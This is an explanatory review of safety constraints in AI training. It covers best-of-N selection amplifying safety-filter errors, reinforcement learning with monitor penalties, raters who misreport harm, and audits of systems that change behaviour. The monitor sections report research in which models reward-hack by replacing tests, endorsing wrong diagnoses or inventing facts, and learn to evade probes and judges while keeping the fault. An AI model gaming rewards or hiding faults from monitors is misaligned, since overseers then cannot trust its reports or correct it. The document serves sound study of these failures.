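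The increase with Beaver falls far short of the near certainty in the toy example. The decrease with Skywork doesn't guarantee safety at larger N, because a few extreme rewards for unsafe answers might appear only in larger samples. The theory also assumes independent answers. A system that keeps revising an answer to improve its scores might exploit the filter's errors more strongly, but the paper doesn't measure this.

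### Limiting amplification

The paper's remedy is to keep the selection close to a random choice among the accepted answers. For each accepted answer, let w be its probability under the selection procedure divided by its probability under random choice. An answer that the procedure makes twice as likely has w = 2. The average of w under random choice is always 1, and its variance V measures how strongly the procedure concentrates on particular answers. (The paper writes this as a coverage coefficient, which equals 1 + V.)

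Let κ be the contamination, so that random choice returns an unsafe answer with probability κ. The coverage bound states that

|unsafe rate − κ| ≤ √(V × κ(1 − κ)).

To see why, give each unsafe answer the value 1 and each safe answer 0. The difference on the left is then the covariance between w and this value, apart from its sign. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are √V and √(κ(1 − κ)).

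For plain best-of-N, V is roughly half the number of accepted answers. With 2.5% contamination, as in the toy example, the bound guarantees nothing beyond about 80 accepted answers. A procedure that keeps V fixed has a limit that doesn't grow with N.

The authors' version, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips the rewards to a fixed range. It then maximises the average clipped reward minus (β/2) × V, where β sets how strongly it avoids concentration. The solution gives each answer the weight

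w = max(0, (reward − h)/β),

with the cutoff h chosen so that the weights average 1. Suppose three accepted answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, the cutoff is 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the system returns the second answer a third of the time and the third answer two thirds of the time. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 2.7 and the system always returns the third answer, just as best-of-N would.

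V is at most the width of the clipped range divided by β. In the toy example, the range is 4 wide and β is 1, so the coverage bound limits the unsafe rate to about 34%. A step in the paper's proof gives a tighter limit. No weight can exceed 1 + 4/1 = 5, so the unsafe rate is at most five times the contamination, or 12.5%. The same reasoning applies to Taylor's quantiliser. In the simulation, the rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size. With β at 0.02, it rose to 15.2% at 8,192 samples, as the method came closer to plain best-of-N.

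Once amplification is limited, a small average error in the safety model again keeps the share of unsafe answers small. An unsafe answer has a correct score of 0, so it can pass only if the model's error is at least b. If the root-mean-square error is s and the filter accepts a share q of answers, at most s²/(b²q) of the accepted answers are unsafe. With s = 0.1, b = 0.95 and q = 0.8, this is about 1.4%. To use this bound, the developer has to estimate s on the prompts that users actually send, which requires correct safety labels.

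The regularised method can do worse than plain best-of-N. With Skywork and 256 samples, its unsafe rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork usually ranked a safe answer first, and best-of-N always returned that answer, while the regularised method sometimes returned a lower-ranked answer that was unsafe. With Beaver, the regularised method's unsafe rate was closer to that of random choice than best-of-N's was. The method protects against a bad reward model, but it can produce more unsafe answers when the reward model is good.

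### Safety labels from another classifier

The unsafe rates in this experiment all depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such classifiers, including HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests and attacks. On average, the classifiers were only slightly better than chance. That result probably exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only answers that another classifier had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify.

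When a classifier misses harmful answers, the measured rate of harm is too low. According to *False Floors* (2026), if the classifier misses a quarter of harmful answers and raises no false alarms, the true rate is the measured rate divided by 0.75. A measured rate of 9% would then mean a true rate of 12%. False alarms make the measured rate too high.

Errors of this kind could distort the comparison between Beaver and Skywork if they affected some answers more than others. For example, the HarmBench classifier might tend to mistake long, detailed answers for harmful ones, and Beaver might tend to prefer such answers. Part of the rise from 9.1% to 13.4% would then be measurement error. To estimate how much of the rise is real, people could label a random subset of the answers returned with one sample and with 256.

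## Training a model with a penalty from a monitor

Best-of-N selection can exploit a filter's mistakes only if the chatbot already gives answers that the filter misclassifies. Training changes the model itself, so it can make such answers common. A designer may still want to use a monitor during training. A monitor is a classifier, probe or language model that scores each answer for a fault. When the monitor flags an answer, training subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty works like the Lagrange multiplier, except that the designer sets it by hand.

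Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. They built three tasks with loopholes that the model discovers in training without any prompting:

- In the coding task, a program earns 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. The fault is replacing the tests.
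- In the medical task, an answer earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer. A wrong answer still earns half a point if it agrees with the patient's own suggestion. The fault is endorsing a patient's wrong diagnosis.
- In the biography task, the model earns points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double. The fault is inventing facts.

Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. A coding run lasted 400 steps of 256 answers, so the monitor scored about 100,000 answers.

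Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor, a probe and a judge. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations and had been trained on examples of deception and similar behaviour from other datasets. The judge was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which was given a general description of cheating that did not mention the loophole. On coding answers collected beforehand, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%.

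Despite a penalty of 3 points per flag, most coding runs still ended up with the fault, and the trained models solved about as many problems as the untrained one. The policies had learned to lower the monitor's score without stopping the behaviour.

### Random errors and patterned errors

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even though those two were more accurate.

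The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. It flags 90% of faulty answers and 10% of honest ones, so it penalises the fault 80 percentage points more often than honest work. With a penalty of 3, a faulty answer loses 2.4 points more on average. Honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems at the time the fault usually took hold, which gives these average rewards:

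| | No monitor | 90% accurate, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answer | 3.5 | 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 |
| Honest attempt | 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 | 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 |

Honest work now earns the policy more reward than faulty answers do. Changing the style of the faulty answers would not increase their reward, because the monitor's errors do not depend on what an answer contains.

Suppose a real monitor is also 90% accurate, but its errors follow a pattern. Faulty answers come in ten equally common kinds, and the monitor always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. It still flags 10% of honest answers. A test before training would give the same figures for this monitor as for the simulated one. But an answer of the tenth kind earns the full 3.5 points, against 1.25 for an honest attempt, so training reinforces it. As that kind takes over, the share of faulty answers the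 monitor catches falls from 90% towards zero. In the first three runs with the real judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%.

Youden's index is the share of faults caught minus the share of honest answers flagged. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when a checker supplies the whole reward and errs at random, training moves in the right direction if the index is positive and in the wrong direction if it is negative. A positive index is not enough when the monitor's penalty has to outweigh the extra reward from a loophole. In the coding task, the fault earns 1.95 points more reward than an honest attempt, so with a penalty of 3 the index must exceed 65 percentage points. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy has an index of only 40, so by this arithmetic the fault still earns more than an honest attempt. The real probe's index was 41 and the judge's was 64, so the index measured beforehand can't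 explain why they did no better.

Random errors would also leave a budget meaningful. If a monitor catches 90% of faults and flags 10% of honest answers, then

share of answers flagged = 10% + 80% × true fault rate.

At any point in training, a designer who sees 18% of answers flagged can conclude that 10% are faulty. The patterned monitor, however, would flag no answers from a policy whose every answer has the tenth kind of fault.

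In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of patterned errors by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. The checker supplies the reward, so accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a monitor missing a fault. Random errors mostly delayed learning, but patterned acceptance of wrong answers made performance stall or collapse, depending on the pattern. Performance stalled when the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether above or below it. Accepting them on only one side produced a worse model, even though the checker made strictly fewer errors.

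*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, but it cautions that random errors can still do harm. In one study, flipping 10% of individual results lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another, one model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, while another tolerated 40%. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

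### How strong to make the penalty

The same arithmetic gives a minimum penalty. Let w be the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for a correct program, J the monitor's index and s the share of problems that honest attempts solve. A faulty answer earns 3 × (1 − s) more than an honest one before penalties, and loses 3wJ more through them. Honest work therefore pays better when

w × J > 1 − s.

The table applies this to the coding probe at the three thresholds that Wong and colleagues tried, with s at 35%.

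| Probe's threshold | Faults caught | Honest answers flagged | Index | Minimum w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13% | 0.8% | 12 points | 5.3 |
| Middle | 51% | 9.6% | 41 points | 1.6 |
| Low | 88% | 39.7% | 48 points | 1.3 |

A designer might prefer the high threshold because it rarely penalises honest work, but the penalty would then have to be more than five times the reward for a correct program. These minimum penalties assume random errors, so a real probe may need a larger one.

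The experiments are consistent with this explanation. With light penalties or high thresholds, the policies learned the fault despite occasional penalties, without needing to evade the monitor. Across the settings, fewer runs failed when the penalty in the first 20 steps was larger relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65).

Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and w was 2, 40% of runs ended with a policy that avoided being flagged but gave almost no correct answers. The average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for a correct program, which left little incentive to solve the problem. These runs would satisfy a constraint on the fault rate alone, but Wong and colleagues counted them as failures. Stronger penalties were also associated with more evasion of the probe, although this correlation was weak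 (−0.24).

### Dropping flagged answers

Screening removes flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, which gives the policy much less information about what the monitor flags. When the monitor was a probe, screening stopped training from making it worse, though some policies still learned faults that the probe had missed from the beginning. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

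A faulty answer that gets through screening keeps its full 3.5 points and still scores higher than an honest attempt. Screening out 90% of faulty answers therefore slows their growth but doesn't reverse it.

Even with screening by the true labels, which lets no fault through, the fault took over in four of ten runs. The label covered only answers that replaced the tests and also failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but still solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced the habit of replacing the tests. The labels were accurate, but the designers had defined the fault too narrowly. Penalizing any replacement of the tests would have been a better constraint.

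### Better judges and easier problems

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work as a monitor during training. On the coding answers, Qwen3 235B was 85.7% accurate and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, was 85.2% accurate. They also caught almost the same share of faults. After training, the models penalised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those penalised by Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

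Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of the actual fault, taken from three earlier runs without a monitor. It suppressed the fault when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, training lowered the probe's scores about as much as it had lowered the original probe's, so the protection might not last.

Training on easier problems made the fault less likely even without a monitor. On the standard coding problems, which the untrained model solved 20% of the time, all ten unmonitored runs learned the fault. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, only six did, and the fault appeared about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little. The inequality above suggests why easier problems also help a monitor. With a penalty of w = 1, a monitor needs an index of 80 points to break even at a solve rate of 20%, but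 only 51 points at 49%.

### The medical and biography tasks

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons by lowering the monitors' thresholds, replacing some hard problems with easier ones, using more capable judges, and using the probes to screen instead of penalise. The table gives the change in the fault rate compared with training without a monitor.

| Task and monitor | Original version | Improved version |
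|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved medical monitors brought the fault rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole. The probe reduced performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not reduce it. The medical probe also shows that accuracy is a poor summary of how a monitor behaves. Lowering its threshold left its accuracy at about 61%, but raised the share of faults it caught from 18% to 75% and the share of honest answers it flagged from 10% to 48%. Flagging that many honest answers would be a problem in many applications.

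The improved biography judge suppressed the fault, but the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies. The figure was 11% without a monitor and 49% for a model trained with equal weights on detail and accuracy. The biography probe had caught 68% of faults before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model. The researchers also knew what each fault looked like and used labelled examples from the same tasks to set the thresholds. A developer facing an unknown fault would not have that knowledge or those examples.

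### A score of zero

In the settings that failed, the monitor's score often improved while the behaviour didn't. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, asked whether a very low score at the end of training is evidence of success. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 120 steps on short programming problems. The reward depended on one test that the model could see. Each problem also had two hidden tests that weren't used in training, and an answer counted as faulty if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

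The monitor estimated how early the model settled on its final answer in its written reasoning, because the model tended to settle on faulty answers early. One version measured this at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single point. Each version had three runs, differing only in random seed. In all six runs, the median score at the end was exactly zero.

| Monitor | Seed | Median score | Faulty answers | Answers passing every test |
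|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five points | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One point | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One point | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One point | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

A developer who looked only at the score could not tell a run with 9% faults from one with 94%. The average score was no more informative, since with the one-point monitor, the run with the most faults had the lowest average.

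Three seeds per version are enough to show that both outcomes can occur with the same score, but too few to estimate how often each occurs or to rank the two versions. The design also made a zero easy to reach, because the penalty depended on how an answer's score compared with the scores of other answers to the same problem. Other monitors may be more informative.

Zhou and Tao also trained against a probe that had passed the same preliminary test as the other two monitors, but during training they read it at a different position in the text than in the test. Its score was practically zero from the first step, and about 95% to 97% of the final answers were faulty. A low score may therefore mean that the monitor never worked.

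### Checks from outside the training loop

The hidden tests gave information that the scores could not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that some such outside information is necessary, using an argument close to the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. Training leaves the same record whether everything the checker accepts is correct or some of it is wrong, so no alarm based on that record alone can tell the two cases apart. The proof doesn't rule out a language-model judge, which has knowledge from outside the record, but the judge's own errors then become the problem.

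Moya and colleagues propose checking whether some accepted answers are actually correct and using the results to correct the training. In their experiment, a small model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers were accepted but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. The audits were error-free, which is hard to arrange outside a toy task.

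How often a perfect checker is needed depends on the faulty checker's errors. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough when performance would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

### Should some signals stay out of training?

Some safety researchers want to keep probes and other readings of a model's internals out of training and use them only to audit the finished model. If training against a probe teaches the model to satisfy the probe without removing the underlying fault, the developer can no longer rely on that probe for the audit. *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (Nanda, 2026) describes this as the strongest concern. One commenter on the post argues that a developer who trains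 on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and then its internals, but a developer who trains on the internals has nothing left to check. The same commenter expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to remove a fault unless someone has already proved that it hides the fault.

Nanda, who co-wrote the study with three tasks, argues for careful research on using internals in training. All training relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the designer wants, and internals may be the easiest way to specify some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons. Nanda also doubts that probes are reliable enough yet to serve as audits, and considers it an open question whether training against one tool would break the others. Nanda worries more about a probe that the developer keeps retraining during the run than about a fixed one, because the model may end up with internals that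 no probe can read.

The later experiments by Wong and colleagues give each side some support. Nanda had asked how hard it is to break a probe using only rewards, and an ordinary penalty was enough. Training lowered the scores of the probe it used and, to a lesser extent, those of a probe on a nearby layer, but the scores of probes on three other layers did not fall.

Judges tended to lose accuracy together. In runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second language model is therefore a weak independent check on a policy trained against the first. Hidden tests that run the program are a better check, as long as nobody adds their results to the reward.

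## Human raters who misreport harm

Developers use human ratings to train cost models and check monitors, so the raters help decide what counts as safe. Some raters may have a stake in the result, for example because they own shares in the developer or like the political slant of a chatbot that others find harmful.

Suppose five raters privately rate a system's harm at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the system passes if the average is at most 0.25. The honest average is 0.34, so the system fails. If the last rater reports 0 instead of 0.5, the average falls to 0.24 and the system passes. The rater who thinks the system is most harmful can lower the average the most by underreporting, and in this example is the only one who could change the result alone, because the ratings have to fall by a total of at least 0.45.

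The median, or middle rating, stays at 0.3 after the same lie, but two raters can lower it enough by colluding. If the last two both report 0, the ratings are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the median is 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.25. Under a median, the system passes when at least three of the five reports are within the limit, and the first rater's honest 0.2 is already one of them. If all five raters had privately put the harm above 0.25, three would have had to collude.

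A median can also mislead when everyone is honest. Suppose three raters put the harm at 0.1, while two who belong to a group the chatbot insults put it at 0.9. The average is 0.42, but the median is 0.1. The median stays low however high those two ratings are, which protects against two dishonest raters but also hides a harm that only two honest raters see.

### Strategyproofness

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof for raters who want the final figure to be as close as possible to their own. If a rater's own figure is 0.4 and the median is 0.3, misreporting can only move the median down, further from 0.4.

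A rater who wants the system to pass can gain by underreporting harm, even when the ratings are combined by taking their median. If the private ratings are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the middle rater can lower the median from 0.3 to 0.2 by reporting 0. The median is strategyproof in the sense that raters have no incentive to misstate the result they want, but a safety constraint needs them to report what they believe about harm.

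### One labeller against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who try to steer a trained policy. Each of k labellers compares n fixed pairs of answers. A labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail or politeness, and the weights differ between people. Honest labellers choose according to their own weights, while strategic ones choose according to false weights they invent. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward under the true weights.

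In one of the paper's examples, the first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about politeness, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no politeness. With honest reports, A has the higher total reward, 1 to 3/4. If the first labeller pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, B wins by 3/4 to 1/2. The first labeller's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to zero. The lie works against a published method that maximises total reward, and a similar lie works against one that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

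A single labeller who lies can do almost unlimited damage to the method that maximises the total. In an example of the paper's construction, ten labellers give usefulness a weight of 1, and answer A has 9.9 units of it. Answer B has none, but it has 10 units of a formatting quirk that nobody cares about and 0.1 units of something an eleventh labeller likes. If the largest possible weight is 10, the eleventh labeller can claim to give the quirk that weight, and B wins by 100 to 99. The true total falls from 99 to 0.1, and the eleventh labeller gains only 0.1. The lie succeeds because the honest labellers' weights are far below the maximum.

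However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total value to them. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always follow the same voter. Suppose that voter values one answer at 1 and a second at almost 1, while nine others value the first at 0 and the second at 1. Following the voter gives a total of 1, while choosing the second answer would give almost 10. Picking the voter at random does not help if all ten have different favourites but share a second choice.

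### Taking the median of each weight

The paper's own algorithm gets around this limit by assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, like a row of separate dials. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights, with a margin of error.
2. For every combination of weights within those margins, take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the policy whose worst reward across all these medians is highest.

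If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, only the sign of each feature's median weight would matter. The policy would turn a feature fully up if its median were positive and fully down if it were negative. A labeller who wants more of a feature would gain nothing by exaggerating, because reporting a larger positive weight would not change the median's sign.

With real data, estimation errors can flip a sign, so a small incentive to lie remains. The gain from lying is at most of order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and κ measures how well the labeller's comparisons cover every policy that could result. Good coverage is needed for all these policies, rather than only the best one as in standard guarantees, because a false report could lead to a very different policy.

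If every labeller is honest, the loss of average reward is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out coverage, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. The second term becomes as small as the first only when n reaches k³. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten labellers would each need about 1,000 comparisons, and 100 labellers would each need about a million.

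The first term also depends on an unstated assumption in the paper's proof, that the median and the mean converge as the number of labellers grows. This is false if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 70% of labellers mildly enjoy a certain kind of joke, with a weight of 0.1, and 30% find it very hurtful, with a weight of −1. The mean weight is −0.23, but the median is 0.1 however many people the developer asks, so the algorithm would tell as many of these jokes as it could. Opinions about harm are probably often lopsided in this way.

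### Voting on each answer

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that repeatedly chooses between two answers. They prove that the developer can settle each choice by a strategyproof vote, in which people say which answer they prefer but not how strongly. Voting honestly is always best for each person because their welfare is the sum of what they gain or lose on each choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because each vote has only two options and preferences add up across votes.

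One strategyproof rule is to answer each question as a randomly chosen person would. Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, has the same average effect on welfare as letting a random labeller answer, if the training questions resemble the ones users ask. RLHF is also strategyproof if labellers always pick the answer they prefer. In the usual model, however, people choose less consistently when they care less, so they can benefit from exaggerating. Someone who prefers an answer by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, but can raise that to 99% by acting as though the difference were 5 units.

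A labeller who lies does far less damage here than in the formatting-quirk example. If they supply 1% of the labels for every question, they can change the random labeller's answer at most 1% of the time. The almost unlimited damage in the earlier example comes from estimating each person's weights separately and adding them up.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also reduce welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random-person rule can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare, for example when a few people care strongly and most others weakly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, but some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

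### From preferences to a harm budget

The impossibility result carries over to a constraint on harm if the labellers' reports also determine the reward, because a harm budget too large to have any effect leaves the same problem as having no constraint. The median algorithm's guarantee does not carry over, because a harm budget makes the allowed setting of each dial depend on the others.

Suppose a chatbot can give detailed answers about chemistry or computer security, and full detail on either subject uses up the whole harm budget. Three labellers value the detail as follows.

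| | Chemistry | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 4 | 2 |
| Labeller B | 2 | 6 |
| Labeller C | 6 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

Without the budget, both medians are positive, so the chatbot gives full detail on both subjects and exaggeration is pointless. The budget forces it to choose between them, and it picks security. If labeller A claims to value chemistry at 10, the median for chemistry rises to 6 and the chatbot switches to chemistry. A then gets 4 instead of 2, while the total falls from 13 to 12.

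Wojtowicz and colleagues limit harm by setting a minimum welfare for each person, but their strategyproofness theorems do not cover these limits. Suppose two people prefer answer A by 4 units each, a third prefers answer B by 2, and nobody may lose more than 0.5 compared with a coin toss. The best model gives answer A 75% of the time, which leaves the third person exactly 0.5 worse off. The third person can lower the chance of answer A to 60%, and their own loss to 0.2, by claiming to prefer B by 5 units.

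In that example people report harm to themselves, so they have a reason to overstate it. Overstating harm wastes reward but does not put the true harm over its limit. Raters who judge harm to other people, and who would benefit from the system's release, have a reason to understate it, which is more dangerous. If they mark harmful answers as harmless, a cost model trained on their labels will give similar answers low scores. The confidence test of Chittepu and colleagues would not detect this error.

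Most work on dishonest labels has studied preferences and rewards. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change the labels but not the answers. Such an annotator could corrupt harm comparisons in the same way.

### Questions with known answers

A company can try to deter misreporting by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows and paying a bonus to raters who get them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this scheme for raters who would rather not make an effort. If effort were fixed, the test would become reliable exponentially fast as the number of questions, n, grew. But raters respond to a more precise test by cutting their effort until they only just pass. The variance of the result then shrinks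 only like 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces it by a factor of about 14.

The paper concludes that golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary ones. In an experiment with 90 annotators, such questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

There is good evidence that golden questions, whose answers the company already knows, can catch careless raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters may also be strategic or ideologically motivated, and such raters can answer the golden questions correctly. A rater who wants a system to pass can judge every clear case honestly and lie only about the doubtful ones, where the company has no known answer.

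It is often unclear how harmful a request is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined harm ratings from 100 people on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), which found that judgements of harm depend on the rater's traits as well as on the request. Because honest ratings vary this much, a few deliberately false ones would be hard to detect.

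Removing inconsistent raters also shifts the results, because their inconsistency was not purely random. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. On the five raters' scale, 13 points is 0.13, more than the 0.09 by which their honest average exceeded the limit.

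### Payments and collusion

Peer prediction pays raters without needing known answers by scoring each report on how well it correlates with other people's. According to Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, honest reporting under the usual schemes gives the best score only on average, which is not enough for a rater who cares only about reaching a bonus threshold. Their scheme makes honesty best for anyone who prefers a higher score, at least when reports have two possible values.

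A rater with a stake in the result cares about more than the score. Suppose a rater would gain $1,000 if the system passed, and a lie has a 2% chance of changing the result. The lie is worth $20 on average, so the rater profits from lying unless it lowers their expected bonuses by more than $20. Taking the median of the ratings helps because it makes one lie less likely to change the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

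Raters who collude are harder to deter, since they can agree on false reports and still score well. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves its main results only for a model that deceives alone.

Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate corrections to misleading posts, has a similar weakness. Its algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the consensus. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. The filter worked well while fewer than 10% of raters were deliberately marking down helpful notes. At about 12%, these raters shifted the consensus even without coordinating, so the filter stopped removing them and the algorithm published no helpful notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found, in real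 data from X, that attackers could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

Drawing a larger panel at random makes collusion less effective. Suppose 20% of honest raters would rate a system's harm within the limit, and 10% of the pool colludes by always reporting zero harm. If the system passes when the panel's median rating is within the limit, it has a 14% chance of passing with five raters, compared with 6% if everyone were honest. With 25 raters, the chance is about 1% even with collusion. This works only if nobody with a stake in the result chooses the panel.

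## Audits and safety tests whose subject can change its answers

Honest testers are of little use if a product behaves well only during the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars met the legal standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allows, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

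The laboratory's instruments were accurate, so better instruments or more tests in the same laboratory would not have exposed Volkswagen's fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between emissions in tests and on the road, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. Volkswagen at first denied using software to cheat the tests, then admitted it in September 2015. It later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay $4.3 billion in penalties and accept an outside monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The EPA added screening for such software to its oversight of carmakers.

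A company can also corrupt the signal by leaving facts out of its report. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Federal regulators required a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's report left out the dragging.

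Cruise employees had tried to show the regulators a video that morning, but the part with the dragging did not play. They handed over a copy later that day, but the company never corrected its written report and left the dragging out of another one ten days after the crash. The video revealed the omission, which the regulators could not have found from the written report alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the settlement, which consisted of a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and a deferred prosecution, and gave the company credit for cooperating.

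### An audit that survives a change of model

A company can replace an AI model after an audit, so an accurate audit may soon be out of date. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study a company that answers truthfully during the audit and switches models afterwards. Their auditor wants to know the gap between two groups' approval rates (demographic parity) and can send the company any application and see its decision. The company must not change the answers it has given, because the auditor could ask the same questions again, but it can change its decisions on all other applications.

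An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. Random sampling often fails this test. Suppose a group has 200 members, the auditor asks about 100 of them at random, and the company approves 60. The auditor's estimate of 60% is probably close. After the audit, the company can reject the other 100, which lowers the group's approval rate to 30% without changing any answer it gave the auditor.

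An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can do much better. Suppose the company approves everyone above some cutoff on a score from 1 to 1,000. The auditor asks about a score of 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions identify the only cutoff that fits the answers, so the company can't change any decision without getting caught or switching to a different kind of model. Yan and Zhang give a procedure that needs the fewest questions in the worst case among non-random ones, but it is too hard to compute for large models.

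Most modern models are far more flexible than a cutoff. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. Such a model's decision about one applicant puts no limit on its decision about the next, so the gap between two groups can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points. If the auditor asks about 10% of each group, the company still controls the other 90% and can move the gap within a range of 180 points, compared with 200 before the audit.

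The experiments covered four types of model with 500 settings, on three datasets, with audits of 10% of the data. On the larger datasets, a company using simple linear models could change the gap only a little. On two of the three datasets, a company using the most flexible models could change it almost freely. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators therefore need more access than the right to ask questions and see answers.

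### When the company knows what the auditor expects

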